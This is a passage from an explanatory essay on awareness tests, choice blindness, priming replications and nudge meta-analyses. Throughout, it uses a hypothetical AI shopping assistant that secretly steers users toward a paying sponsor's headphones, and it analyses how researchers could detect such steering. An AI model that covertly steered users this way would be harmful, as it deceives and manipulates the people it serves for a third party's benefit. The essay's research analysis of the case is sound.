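2. Did anything about the assistant seem odd?
3. Did anything it said affect which headphones you chose?
4. Did it seem to favour one brand?
5. Did you suspect that a manufacturer was paying for its recommendation?

The third question concerns awareness of the effect, and the last two concern awareness of the aim. In a study with hidden words, the researcher would also ask whether the participant had noticed any, to check for awareness of the stimulus. A shopper who mentions a sponsor at question 1 almost certainly suspected one, but a shopper who says yes only at question 5 may have got the idea from the question.

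Participants also withhold what they know. In a 1998 experiment by Brad Sagarin and colleagues, a confederate gave 81 participants the answer to a task in advance, and only one admitted it afterwards. Presumably some people don't want to spoil the study, and others want to finish sooner.

### What an awareness test has to do

In an influential 2014 review, Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four demands on any test of awareness:

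- **Reliability:** things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter, shouldn't affect the answers.
- **Relevance:** the test should ask about the information that actually drove the behaviour.
- **Immediacy:** it should come during the behaviour or as soon afterwards as possible, before people forget.
- **Sensitivity:** it should give people the best chance of retrieving what they know, for instance by showing them the same cues again.

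Doyen and colleagues applied much the same list to funnelled debriefing and concluded that it fails on every count. Their conclusion is fair when the claim is that people never saw a flashed word, but it seems too harsh for the shopping assistant. Participants who believed a company was paying for the advice should still remember that when they fill in the questionnaire ten minutes later. The bigger problem is that they may be reluctant to say so.

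Newell and Shanks reviewed several areas of decision research by these standards and found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in any of them. The journal published replies alongside the review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that poor measures limit the evidence but thought the review understated the evidence that exists. They also argued that the mind's structure probably allows people to know things they can't report. Uhlmann, in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, discussed the difficulty of proving an absence. Other critics worried that questioning people while they decide makes them decide more consciously than usual. Newell and Shanks had cited one experiment in which such questions didn't change people's accuracy, though the questions might have affected their decisions in other ways.

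Shanks and Newell rejected the view that decisions should be presumed unconscious until someone proves otherwise. Who bears the burden of proof matters a lot, because researchers who use weak tests tend to confirm whatever they assumed at the start.

### Why people misreport their reasons

The case against trusting people's explanations goes back to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). It reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. When asked for their reasons, shoppers praised the quality of the pair they had picked, and they denied that its position had influenced them.

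Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little access to the causes of their choices. When asked for a reason, people give a plausible one based on their general ideas about why people do things. An outsider with the same ideas would give much the same explanation, so even when people explain their own choices correctly, they may not be relying on introspection.

Newell and Shanks don't think the stockings study shows unconscious influence. Shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right. If each shopper followed the rule "prefer the new pair if it's no worse than the previous one", they would end up with the rightmost pair, and "quality" would be an honest explanation of their choice. Position would matter only because it set the order of inspection. Similarly, someone who sees flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's isn't unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

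This objection is a strong one in psychology, but it does little to excuse a sponsored assistant. Suppose the assistant keeps bringing up comfort because the sponsor's headphones are comfortable, and the shopper then says that she chose them for comfort. Her report is accurate and she has full access to her own reasoning, but she doesn't know that someone arranged for comfort to be on her mind. Critics of manipulation need to show only that she didn't know about this arrangement, so they don't have to take sides on how much of the mind is unconscious.

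People may also know more about their decisions than they can put into words. In a study that Newell and Shanks describe, doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts showing how much weight different doctors had given to each symptom or test result, and picked the three that seemed most like their own. About half included their own chart, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The doctors' insight was far from perfect, but the result suggests that recognition is a better test of awareness than an open question.

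In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people often fail to notice when they are given something they didn't choose, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons, but on three trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the swap at the time on about 13% of those trials, and on no more than 26% when including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. When they missed the swap, people explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

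In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the trick at a supermarket with 180 shoppers, who compared two jams or two teas and then sampled their favourite again. The jars had a compartment at each end, so the researchers could secretly swap the samples by turning the jars over. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with the most different pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, they missed about half.

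These experiments show that a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence about what caused a choice. A shopper who gives three good reasons for buying the sponsor's headphones might have given three equally good ones for another pair. But the choices in the experiments were quick and had nothing at stake, and people would surely notice a swap if the choice mattered a great deal to them. The experiments also don't show that people can't know why they chose something.

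### People wrongly labelled unaware

Even a well-designed awareness test can mislead if researchers use it to pick out unaware participants after the fact. Often a group scores somewhat above chance, so researchers exclude everyone who did well and look for an influence among the rest. Shanks (2016) explains in *Regressive research* why this tends to produce false evidence of unconscious influence.

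Suppose that 300 people take a test of 40 trials with two options each, and that everyone's true accuracy is 55% because they are all slightly aware of the stimulus. With only 40 trials, about 95 of them will score 50% or less by chance, and the researcher will label them unaware. Now suppose that the stimulus speeds up everyone's responses by 10 milliseconds, but only because they are slightly aware of it. The people labeled unaware will also be 10 milliseconds faster, so the researcher will wrongly conclude that the stimulus influenced people who were unaware of it.

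The mistake is to treat an unlucky score as a true one. The 95 people average about 46% on the first test but would average 55% on a retest. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs with any imperfect measure, including the questionnaires in a study of the shopping assistant. If researchers drop everyone who admits to suspecting a sponsor and call the rest unaware, some of those remaining will have suspected one without saying so.

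Shanks checked this with data from an experiment in which 40 people searched for a letter in cluttered displays, some of which were repeated. People found the letter faster in the repeated displays. In a later test, they had to say which quarter of the screen the letter belonged in, and 14 of them did no better than chance. Those 14 had still been 116 milliseconds faster on the repeated displays, which looks like unconscious learning. But when they took the awareness test again, nine improved and only two got worse, and as a group they were no longer at chance.

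Shanks also reanalysed a well-known experiment by Asael Sklar and colleagues, who had reported that people can do subtraction unconsciously. Of their 42 participants, 34 scored above chance on the awareness test. Sklar's team excluded 25 people and found the effect among the remaining 17. Shanks produced a similar pattern with a simulation in which none of the simulated participants had any unconscious knowledge.

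Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, replied that Shanks had overestimated the error, and a rejoinder, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, defended the warning. The size of the error varies from study to study, and showing that it could explain a result doesn't prove that it did. But the risk is no longer much disputed. Stockart's group, which included both Shanks and Goldstein, called it essential for researchers to explain why mislabelled participants don't account for their results.

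Shanks's remedy is to use one test to select the unaware people and another to check that they really are unaware. This takes little extra work, because the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials of a single test can serve as the two tests.

### The disclosure comparison

Following Strudler's definition, researchers can compare shoppers who know the aim of an attempt to influence them with shoppers who don't. This tests unawareness of the aim without relying on people's reports of their own thoughts. It also measures how much of the influence depends on secrecy.

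Suppose that researchers randomly assign shoppers to three versions of the headphone assistant. These numbers are invented:

| Version of the assistant | Shoppers who choose the sponsor's headphones |
|---|---|
| Neutral advice | 30% |
| Steering, payment not disclosed | 60% |
| Steering, payment disclosed | 45% |

Secret steering adds 30 percentage points. Disclosure removes 15 of them, so half of the effect depended on shoppers not being told:

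(60 − 45) / (60 − 30) = 0.5

This figure describes the group. It can't identify which shoppers would have chosen differently if they had known.

The main flaw is that a disclosure lowers trust in the assistant as well as informing shoppers, and some people will resist a sponsored product out of irritation even if it's the best one for them. Part of the 15-point drop may therefore be a reaction to the notice, which would make the steering look more dependent on secrecy than it was. Shoppers who skip the notice remain as unaware as before, which can make the steering look less dependent on secrecy than it was.

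A fourth group of shoppers, given neutral advice and the same notice about the payment, would help separate the effects of distrust and secrecy. If only 20% of them chose the sponsor's headphones instead of 30%, the notice alone would have lowered the share by 10 points. Steering would then add 25 points with the notice (from 20% to 45%) and 30 without it (from 30% to 60%), so only 5 points of the steering effect would depend on secrecy. This calculation assumes that distrust lowers the share by the same number of points whether or not the assistant is steering, which may well be false. If the notice reduces trust in a pushy assistant more than in a neutral one, distrust explains more than 10 points of the 15-point drop among steered shoppers, and secrecy explains fewer than 5.

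The 45% who choose the product after disclosure know about the payment, but they may still not realise how much the sales talk influenced them. To test for unawareness of the effect, researchers can compare what people believe they would have chosen without the steering with what the neutral control group chose. Of 100 shoppers who are secretly steered, 60 choose the product. If 54 of those 60 say they would have chosen it anyway, but the control group suggests that only about 30 would have, then at least 24 of them are probably wrong, although nobody can tell which 24.

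### What a conversation can show

Researchers who claim that someone was unaware should say what she was unaware of, show that it influenced her, and use a test that could have detected any awareness she had. The transcript of a chat with an AI system provides only part of this evidence.

The transcript shows which words were on her screen. This usually establishes whether she could perceive the stimulus, but not whether she read every line. The transcript also shows whether the assistant disclosed a payment and whether she asked about one. If it contains no hint of the payment and she had no other source of information, she almost certainly didn't know about it. Unawareness is therefore much easier to establish for a secret contract than for a flashed word, which she might have glimpsed. But the transcript can't rule out a general suspicion that assistants like this one take money from somebody,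 since she may have had one without mentioning it.

Her opening messages may record what she wanted before the assistant began to steer her, which is better evidence than her later memory. The assistant could also ask her at the end why she chose the headphones, but she would be answering the system that had steered her, just after making the choice.

The transcript doesn't show what she would have chosen without the steering. Someone with access to the system can rerun her messages without the sponsor's instructions and see how the advice changes, but not how she would have responded to the new advice. Finding that out requires randomly assigning other shoppers to use the assistant with or without those instructions. The company running the assistant could easily do this, but outside researchers generally have to build an imitation of the assistant first.

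## Experiments on subliminal messages and priming

The modern fear of hidden messages goes back largely to James Vicary, a market researcher. In a book review, Messaris describes a press conference on 12 September 1957 at which Vicary announced that he had advertised to cinema audiences without their noticing. *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008) reports his claims that the words "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" had flashed for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds during screenings of the film *Picnic*, and that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%.

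About 20 members of Congress wrote to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957). Some citizens feared that the technique could "brainwash" Americans with foreign ideologies. The commission's engineers thought viewers would probably notice that something had appeared, even if they couldn't read it, because a television image stayed on the screen for about a thirtieth of a second. Vicary said he had solved this problem but wouldn't say how. In January 1958 his company demonstrated the process to the commission and to members of Congress. He told reporters that he wanted permission to use it on television, according to Motion Picture Daily (1958). That June the American networks and the National Association of Broadcasters banned it. The federal broadcasting rules still have an entry on the subject,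 which refers to a notice from 1974 (FindLaw, *Subliminal perception*).

By then Vicary's story had been discredited. According to the advertising magazine B&T, the cinema's manager told Motion Picture Daily that the experiment had made no difference. Vicary couldn't reproduce his result under controlled conditions, and in 1962 he admitted that he had collected an amount of data "too small to be meaningful". Most later accounts go further and call the whole experiment an invention. Even honest figures would have proved little, because Vicary had no control group and the film, *Picnic*, might itself have increased popcorn sales. Fullerton (2010), in *A virtual social H‐bomb*, judges many of the reactions wildly overblown and blames the fearful intellectual climate of the time. In *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, the 4A's, the American advertising agencies' association, reports no evidence that advertisers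 ever used the technique widely.

### Subliminal advertising under controlled conditions

Proper tests soon followed. Melvin DeFleur and Robert Petranoff advertised a food product on an Indianapolis television station, subliminally in one week and with ordinary, eye-catching advertisements in another. Sales rose 1% in the subliminal week, which could easily have been chance, and 282% in the week of ordinary advertisements. In early 1958 the Canadian broadcaster CBC flashed "phone now" at its viewers, and the trade paper Advertising Age reported that nobody did. Charles Trappey's 1996 meta-analysis of experiments on subliminal advertising and consumer choice found only a very small average effect.

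In the best-known positive result, from 2006, Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, too briefly for people to consciously see it, then asked them to choose a drink. People exposed to the name chose Lipton Ice more often than a control group did, but only if they were thirsty. A 2011 follow-up by some of the same researchers found that people's drinking habits limited the effect further.

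This is a much smaller claim than Vicary's. At most, the flashes steered people who were already thirsty towards one of the drinks on offer, moments later and in a laboratory. They didn't make anyone thirsty. Visible advertising would presumably work better.

### From related words to slower walking

People who have just read the word "doctor" recognise "nurse" as an English word slightly faster than they otherwise would. This effect is called semantic priming, and psychologists have little doubt that it is real. The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so activating one partly activates its neighbours, and people then need less evidence to recognise them. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012) note in *Priming of Social Distance?* that hundreds of laboratories have directly replicated effects of this sort. These effects replicate well partly because each participant responds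 to many related and unrelated words, so researchers can compare the same person's responses to both and average out most of the noise.

Behavioural priming, also called social priming, is a more ambitious idea than semantic priming. Suppose a student reads the words "bingo", "wrinkle" and "Florida". They make her think of old people, perhaps without her noticing, and that thought activates traits she associates with old age, such as slowness. This much resembles semantic priming. The theory adds that the mind uses overlapping representations to perceive slow walking and to walk slowly, so the student herself slows down. *The Perception-Behavior Expressway* (2001), by Ap Dijksterhuis and John Bargh, sets out the case for this last step, which psychologists call the perception-behaviour link. Evidence that reading "doctor" helps people recognise "nurse" faster does not support the link, because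 recognising a word is not the same as acting on it.

The classic demonstration is by Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*. They asked 30 New York students to make sentences out of scrambled words, supposedly as a language test. For half of the students, the test contained words associated with old age, but none that referred to slowness. As each student left, a confederate with a hidden stopwatch timed the student's walk along 9.75 metres of corridor. Students given the old-age words took about a second longer than the others. A second sample of 30 gave almost the same result.

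The students could see the words, so this experiment was not subliminal, but they supposedly did not notice the words' purpose or effect. The same article also reports a subliminal experiment, in which 41 students reacted with slightly more hostility to a computer fault if the screen had been flashing photographs of Black rather than white men. Bargh and colleagues did not believe in Vicary's method either. They argued that a flashed picture of a Pepsi bottle would only activate the idea of Pepsi, whereas the words they had shown the students activated traits, which include knowledge of how to behave.

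Bargh and colleagues had thin evidence that the students were unaware of the theme. When asked informally, none of the students in the corridor experiments said they had noticed it. The researchers then gave the test to another 19 students, followed by a funnelled debriefing, and only one saw a connection with old age. But they had randomly assigned these students to the two versions of the test, so about half had probably read no words about old age. A fairer figure would be one out of nine or ten students, which is a very small sample.

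### What the experimenters expected

In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students and timed them with hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The students who had read words about old age walked no more slowly than the others.

They then ran a second experiment with 50 students and ten experimenters. They told half of the experimenters that the words would slow people down and the other half that they would speed people up. To make this convincing, they used an actor as each experimenter's first participant, who behaved as predicted. The experimenters knew who had read which words. They timed the walks by stopwatch, and the sensors also recorded them.

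| Experiment | Timing | Words about old age | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargh, first sample | Stopwatch | 8.28 s | 7.30 s |
| Bargh, second sample | Stopwatch | 8.20 s | 7.23 s |
| Doyen, first experiment | Sensors | 6.27 s | 6.39 s |
| Doyen, experimenters expecting slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| The same walks | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Doyen, experimenters expecting faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
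| The same walks | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The sensors detected slower walking only when the experimenters expected it. Experimenters who expected faster walking made timing errors in that direction, so their stopwatches showed a speedup that hadn't happened. Doyen and colleagues suspect that the students picked up on changes in the experimenters' manner. But expectation alone can't explain all the results, because the words about old age did not make students walk faster for experimenters who expected them to. Each half of the experiment had about 25 students, so the details of this pattern may not be reliable.

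It also doesn't follow that the experimenter's expectations produced the 1996 result. The original article reports that the experimenter who gave the test had packed the tests in advance and picked packets at random to keep himself from knowing which version a student had, though Doyen and colleagues wrote that it reported no such precautions. He could still have glimpsed the test when he came back into the room, and in the Brussels experiment a glance was enough to tell the versions apart.

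The Brussels experiments also weaken the claim of unawareness. In the first, only 4 of the 60 students who had read the words about old age mentioned the theme when asked open questions. But when these students had to choose among pictures of four kinds of people, they picked the old person more often than chance. In the second, the students who had slowed down reported, on average, that they were walking more slowly than usual. They were at least partly aware of the effect, although nearly all of the primed students denied any link with the language test.

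Bargh objected that the Brussels test contained too many words about old age and that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. In Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack points out that Doyen's team had surveyed 80 people to choose suitable words, and that another replication they ran later to address Bargh's criticisms also failed. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a further failed replication by Pashler and colleagues in 2011.

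Schimmack also found signs of trouble in studies published long before 2012. In 1998, Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared words about old age with neutral words and found statistically insignificant effects of 0.25 and 0.29, compared with the 1.04 and 0.79 that Bargh's team had reported in 1996. They drew little attention to this because their article was about a different effect, which was significant. When Schimmack combined 15 tests of priming with old age and corrected for publication bias, he got an average effect of 0.42, with a margin of error that just included zero. If the true effect were 0.42, a study of 30 people would detect it about 20% of the time, and two such studies would both succeed about 4% of the time. Bargh's team was therefore either lucky or had something unusual in its set-up.

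### Seventy close replications

One famous failed replication can't settle whether behavioural priming exists, so Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected all the close replications they could find. They found 70 attempts to replicate 49 published findings. The original studies had 63 participants on average. The replications averaged 434, but a few very large ones raised that average, and the median was 126.

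When the replicating team included an author of the original study, 12 of 18 attempts produced a significant effect in the predicted direction, and the average effect was 0.40. When no original author took part, none of 52 attempts succeeded, and the average effect was 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.03.

That is roughly the result to expect if none of the effects were real. Chance alone produces a significant result in the predicted direction about once in 40 attempts, so 52 attempts might yield one or none. If the true effect were 0.40, a replication with 126 people would detect it about 60% of the time, and dozens of independent teams would have succeeded.

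The original researchers may have done so much better because researchers who repeat their own study have more reason to want it to work, and more freedom to leave out attempts that didn't. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, limits that freedom, and only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded. A skill that others lack is a less likely explanation, because more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare.

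The most common defence is that priming depends on context. Words about old age might have slowed down students in New York in the 1990s but not students in Brussels in 2012. This could reasonably explain any one failure, but it could explain all 52 only if every independent team happened to test under conditions that cancelled the effect. If priming worked in some of those settings and not in others, the results should also have varied more than chance predicts, but Mac Giolla and colleagues found that chance accounted for virtually all of the variation.

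A better objection is that independent teams tested only 35 of the findings and did not choose them at random. Sceptics may have picked the studies they found least believable and left the stronger ones untested. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept this possibility but think it is now up to the defenders of priming to produce a successful independent replication.

### The defence from meta-analysis

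Defenders of priming can cite much larger collections of evidence. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues averaged 352 effects of incidentally presented words on behaviour and found an effect size (d) of 0.35. They left out words whose link to the behaviour was metaphorical, including the words about old age that Bargh used, as Scientific American's *What’s Next for Psychology’s Embattled Field of Social Priming* explains. Priming had a stronger effect when it concerned a goal people cared about.

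*Priming Behavior* (2023), by Dai, Yang and colleagues, covered a wider range of primes, including pictures as well as words, and ideas such as money and God. Across 351 studies, the average effect was 0.37. The researchers called priming "a real psychological phenomenon" and said that the effect holds after the most advanced corrections for publication bias. The two meta-analyses are not fully independent, since Dolores Albarracín worked on both.

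Appealing to context is also more persuasive when researchers say in advance which context matters. Esther Papies has found that words such as "diet" and "trim figure" on a menu lead people to choose healthier food, but only if they already want to lose weight. Karremans's thirsty participants fit this pattern. Dai and colleagues report that words naming a behaviour stopped promoting it when people had little reason to value it, although only 8 of their 862 effects came from studies that lowered the value of a goal.

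Some people who had done or promoted the early work changed their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had written of these studies in his 2011 bestseller that "disbelief is not an option". A year later he warned priming researchers of a coming "train wreck" and urged them to replicate their results. Dijksterhuis had reported that thinking about professors made students better at quizzes. He later told Nature that this finding "did not pass the test of time", but he still had no doubt that priming affects behaviour in real life. Bargh complained that critics wanted to throw out everything from before 2010.

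### Checking the criticisms against the data

Schimmack criticizes the 2023 meta-analysis in another post, Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), mainly because averaging biased studies gives a biased average. He adds that few of the studies were preregistered, most used primes people could see, and few checked properly whether people were unaware. Dai's tables confirm all three points: only 3 of the 224 reports mentioned preregistration, visible primes account for 84% of the effects, and only 38% of the effects come from studies with a funnelled debriefing.

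Whether these facts explain the positive average is another matter, and on this the same tables give mixed support.

| Group of effects | Number | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Visible primes | 720 | 0.36 |
| Subliminal primes | 136 | 0.41 |
| With funnelled debriefing | 322 | 0.37 |
| Without funnelled debriefing | 534 | 0.36 |
| Preregistered | 13 | 0.02 |
| Not preregistered | 843 | 0.37 |

There is no sign that effects are larger for visible primes or in studies without a debriefing. Both would be expected if people had simply seen through the experiments and played along. Schimmack is still right that a collection of mostly visible primes can't establish influence outside awareness, and the debriefings are a weak test of it. For studies without a debriefing, Dai and colleagues assume that, because priming is subtle, few people guessed the hypothesis, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

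The subliminal and visible averages could be similar because priming works automatically, whether or not people see the prime, or because journals filtered both kinds of study in the same way. The tables can't distinguish between these explanations.

The 13 preregistered effects, however, average practically zero. Dai and colleagues reply that 13 effects are too few to be decisive, that most came from replications, and that replicators can also bias a study, towards failure. Mac Giolla and colleagues found much the same result in 27 preregistered replications, which weakens the first point, though the two sets may overlap.

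The estimated effect also depends heavily on how one corrects for publication bias. Dai and colleagues applied a model that assumes severe bias. The corrected average is 0.27 if journals favour significant results in either direction, but 0.03 if they favour only those in the predicted direction. Dai and colleagues prefer the first assumption because their collection contains effects in both directions. But a researcher who predicted slower walking and found faster walking would usually have had more trouble publishing, so the true figure may lie between the two. Other corrections left a larger effect, and even the unpublished studies averaged 0.26, which is probably the best evidence in the tables in favour of priming.

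Schimmack also objects that an average says little about any particular kind of priming. Dai's estimates imply that true effects vary from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The range that should contain the true effect of most new studies is then roughly:

0.37 ± 2 × 0.4, or from −0.4 to 1.2

Even if one accepts the average effect, priming is hard to call robust, because a new experiment might show a huge effect, no effect, or the reverse of what the researcher predicted.

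Studies that excluded participants or used statistical controls reported about the same effects as studies that didn't. This weakens his criticism that both practices are warning signs because they give researchers room to adjust their results. Dai and colleagues concede that researchers may have used this freedom in ways they never reported.

### What failed and what did not

Replications have not supported the claim that brief exposure to incidental words or images produces large, dependable changes in what people do. The early studies averaged an effect size of about 0.7 using cues unrelated to the task, but independent teams found no effect when they repeated them. Some narrower effects may be real, particularly when the cue matches something the person already wants, but these too need independent, preregistered tests.

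Semantic priming was never in serious doubt, and the failed replications do not count against every influence that people miss. The words in Bargh's experiment gave students no reason to walk slowly, whereas a sponsored shopping assistant gives the shopper one-sided reasons about a decision she is trying to make at that moment. The chatbots in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues steered people with open praise, and the theory of priming is not needed to explain why that worked. No priming experiment tested what happens when people do not know who is paying for the praise.

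The failures do count against the more exotic worry that an assistant could sell headphones by scattering words like "silence" and "calm" through an unrelated conversation. But nobody can rule out a tiny effect. To have a good chance of detecting an effect size of d = 0.1, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, over 100 times as many as Bargh had. That is a lot for a university laboratory but very few for a company with a million users, so if such a technique worked, the company could find out long before anyone else.

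## Field and laboratory evidence on nudges

A nudge changes how the options themselves appear, which gives it a better chance of affecting what people choose than behavioural priming, which supposedly works through cues unrelated to the decision. The evidence on nudges is also much better, and includes trials that governments ran on millions of people. Researchers still disagree about whether the average nudge has any effect, and only some have tested whether nudges work because people don't notice them.

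### How the main nudges work

A default is what people get if they do nothing. Employees are more likely to end up with a pension when their company enrolls them automatically and lets them opt out than when they have to fill in a form to join. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations for this effect from earlier experiments. Opting out takes effort, so people put it off. They may also read the default as a recommendation, or as a sign of what most people do.

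Whether a default still works once the employee knows why her company chose it depends on which of these explanations applies. If she keeps the default out of inertia, it should still work, because the form takes just as long to fill in. If she takes the default as advice, its effect depends on whom she thinks the advice is meant to help, and she would presumably trust it less if she learned that the pension provider paid her employer for each enrolment.

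Framing is more likely to depend on going unnoticed. A patient who hears from a surgeon that 90% of patients survive, and works out that 10% die, has both descriptions in mind, so the wording should matter less. Reminders and social-norm messages, such as telling people that most of their neighbours pay their taxes on time, work only if people read them. But people may not realise that someone timed the reminder or chose the comparison to influence them. Placing fruit at eye level probably comes closest to working without people noticing anything.

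### The dispute over the average effect

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43, close to a medium effect. They found what they called moderate publication bias but based their main conclusions on the uncorrected average.

Two critical letters followed in the same journal. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the average and got 0.04. They also corrected each type of nudge separately:

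| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Is the average zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | Undecided |
| Information, such as framing and social norms | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strong evidence that it is |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderate evidence that it is |

The last column is based on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For information nudges, the data were about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it wasn't. For structural nudges, the plausible range after correction ran from 0 to 0.43, so defaults could still work.

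The letter's title is easy to misread. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier's team wrote that with hindsight they would have called the letter "No Overall Evidence". They meant that the data didn't settle whether the average effect was zero, and they had found signs that some nudges work.

In the other letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three corrections for publication bias, which gave average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They put more weight on the variation between studies. If publication bias is severe, 95% of the effects would lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08, a range that includes both nudges that backfire badly and nudges with large benefits. Some of that spread may come from the bias. They named defaults as one of the few nudges that can be expected to work consistently.

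### How a correction turns 0.43 into zero

Suppose that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that half of all nudges help and half backfire. If researchers accurately report the nudges that help and leave the rest unpublished, the average published effect will be 0.40, even though the average effect of all nudges is zero.

One kind of correction, called a selection model, estimates how much more likely some results are to be published than others, and uses this to infer what the full set of results looked like. In the collection that Mertens and colleagues assembled, 91% of the estimates are positive. Most are close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones. This distribution looks a lot like the right half of a bell curve, so a model that assumes a bell curve fills in the missing half with unpublished failures, and the average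 falls to about zero.

Ulrich Schimmack, the critic of priming research, argues in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) that this result comes from assuming the true effects follow a bell curve. They could instead be lopsided, with most nudges doing very little, a few doing a lot and hardly any backfiring. The published results would look much the same, with few missing failures to add. The data alone can't show which distribution is right.

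Schimmack also averaged only the positive effects in the critics' models, and got 0.26 for the model that Maier and colleagues used and 0.44 for one that Szaszi and colleagues used. His own method, which uses only positive results and doesn't assume a bell curve, gave 0.37, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.60. He expects about 72% of the significant positive findings to be significant again in an exact replication.

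These figures show that an average near zero doesn't mean every nudge fails. They are less useful to someone planning a new nudge. The positive half of any bell curve, including the imaginary one above, has a positive average, and nobody can be sure in advance that a new nudge will fall in that half.

His objection to the bell curve is stronger. After correction, Maier's team estimated an average effect of about 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If effects follow a bell curve with those figures, about 21% of nudges have an effect above 0.3, but about one in seven backfires by more than 0.3. Reminders and rearranged cafeterias seem unlikely to backfire so often and so strongly.

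### Whether the average means anything

Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the research-methods blog Data Colada, think both sides were arguing about a meaningless number. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the largest and smallest effects that Mertens and colleagues recorded for reminders and for food.

The largest food effect, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served 50% more pasta on some days, and customers who got more ate more. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online experiment in which fewer people chose vegetarian dishes when the menu listed them in a separate section. The researchers had expected this, so one could equally well record it as a success. The average of the two effects, 1.42, does not help predict either.

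The pasta figure is misleading in other ways. Schimmack points out that everyone who finished the plate ate the same amount, which made the standard deviation very small and d very large. For calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.80. Barbara Rolls, who worked on the study, told the bloggers that it involved no nudge. Customers didn't know that the portions varied, but the study had no group that knew, so it can't show whether their ignorance mattered.

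The largest effect for reminders came from a study in which 46 teenagers received text messages about going to bed on time. The messages made no significant difference overall, but they did among the 20 white participants (d = 1.18). Mertens and colleagues included only that result in their average. They had asked for the other teenagers' results and received no reply.

Maier's team replied that averages are useful in this kind of case. Most people would prefer a restaurant with 4.7 stars from 200 reviews to one with 5 stars from two reviews, because two perfect reviews could easily be luck. Similarly, a policymaker should pull the estimate from 20 teenagers towards the average for similar nudges, which reduces it from 1.18 to 0.07.

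The average effect of other nudges is a good guide to a particular nudge if they are similar to it. Maier and colleagues estimated that nudges about money have an average effect of zero, and found no sign that the effect varies between them. Simmons and colleagues point out that this would mean giving people a type of car insurance by default has no more effect than reminding borrowers of a promise to repay. The category is too broad for its average to be much use in predicting the effect of defaults.

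### Trials with nothing left out

A complete record of trials avoids most of this argument, because there are no missing results to guess at. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained such a record from two "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. One worked for the American federal government and the other mostly for American cities. Together they had run 126 suitable trials on 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos compared these with 26 trials from academic journals. The 2020 version of their paper gives the details:

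| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect that a typical nudge needed for reliable detection | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average increase in the desired behaviour | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

In the nudge units' trials, about 17.2% of people did what the government wanted without a nudge, and nudges raised that share by about 1.4 percentage points. The increase is far too consistent to be chance, and letters and emails cost very little. The effect reported in the academic trials was six times as large.

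In the journals, trials whose best result just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance outnumbered those that just missed it by over four to one. In their published analysis, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the academic and nudge-unit trials to selective publication, made worse by small samples. They attribute most of the rest to differences in the nudges. Academics more often met people face to face, while the nudge units relied on letters and emails.

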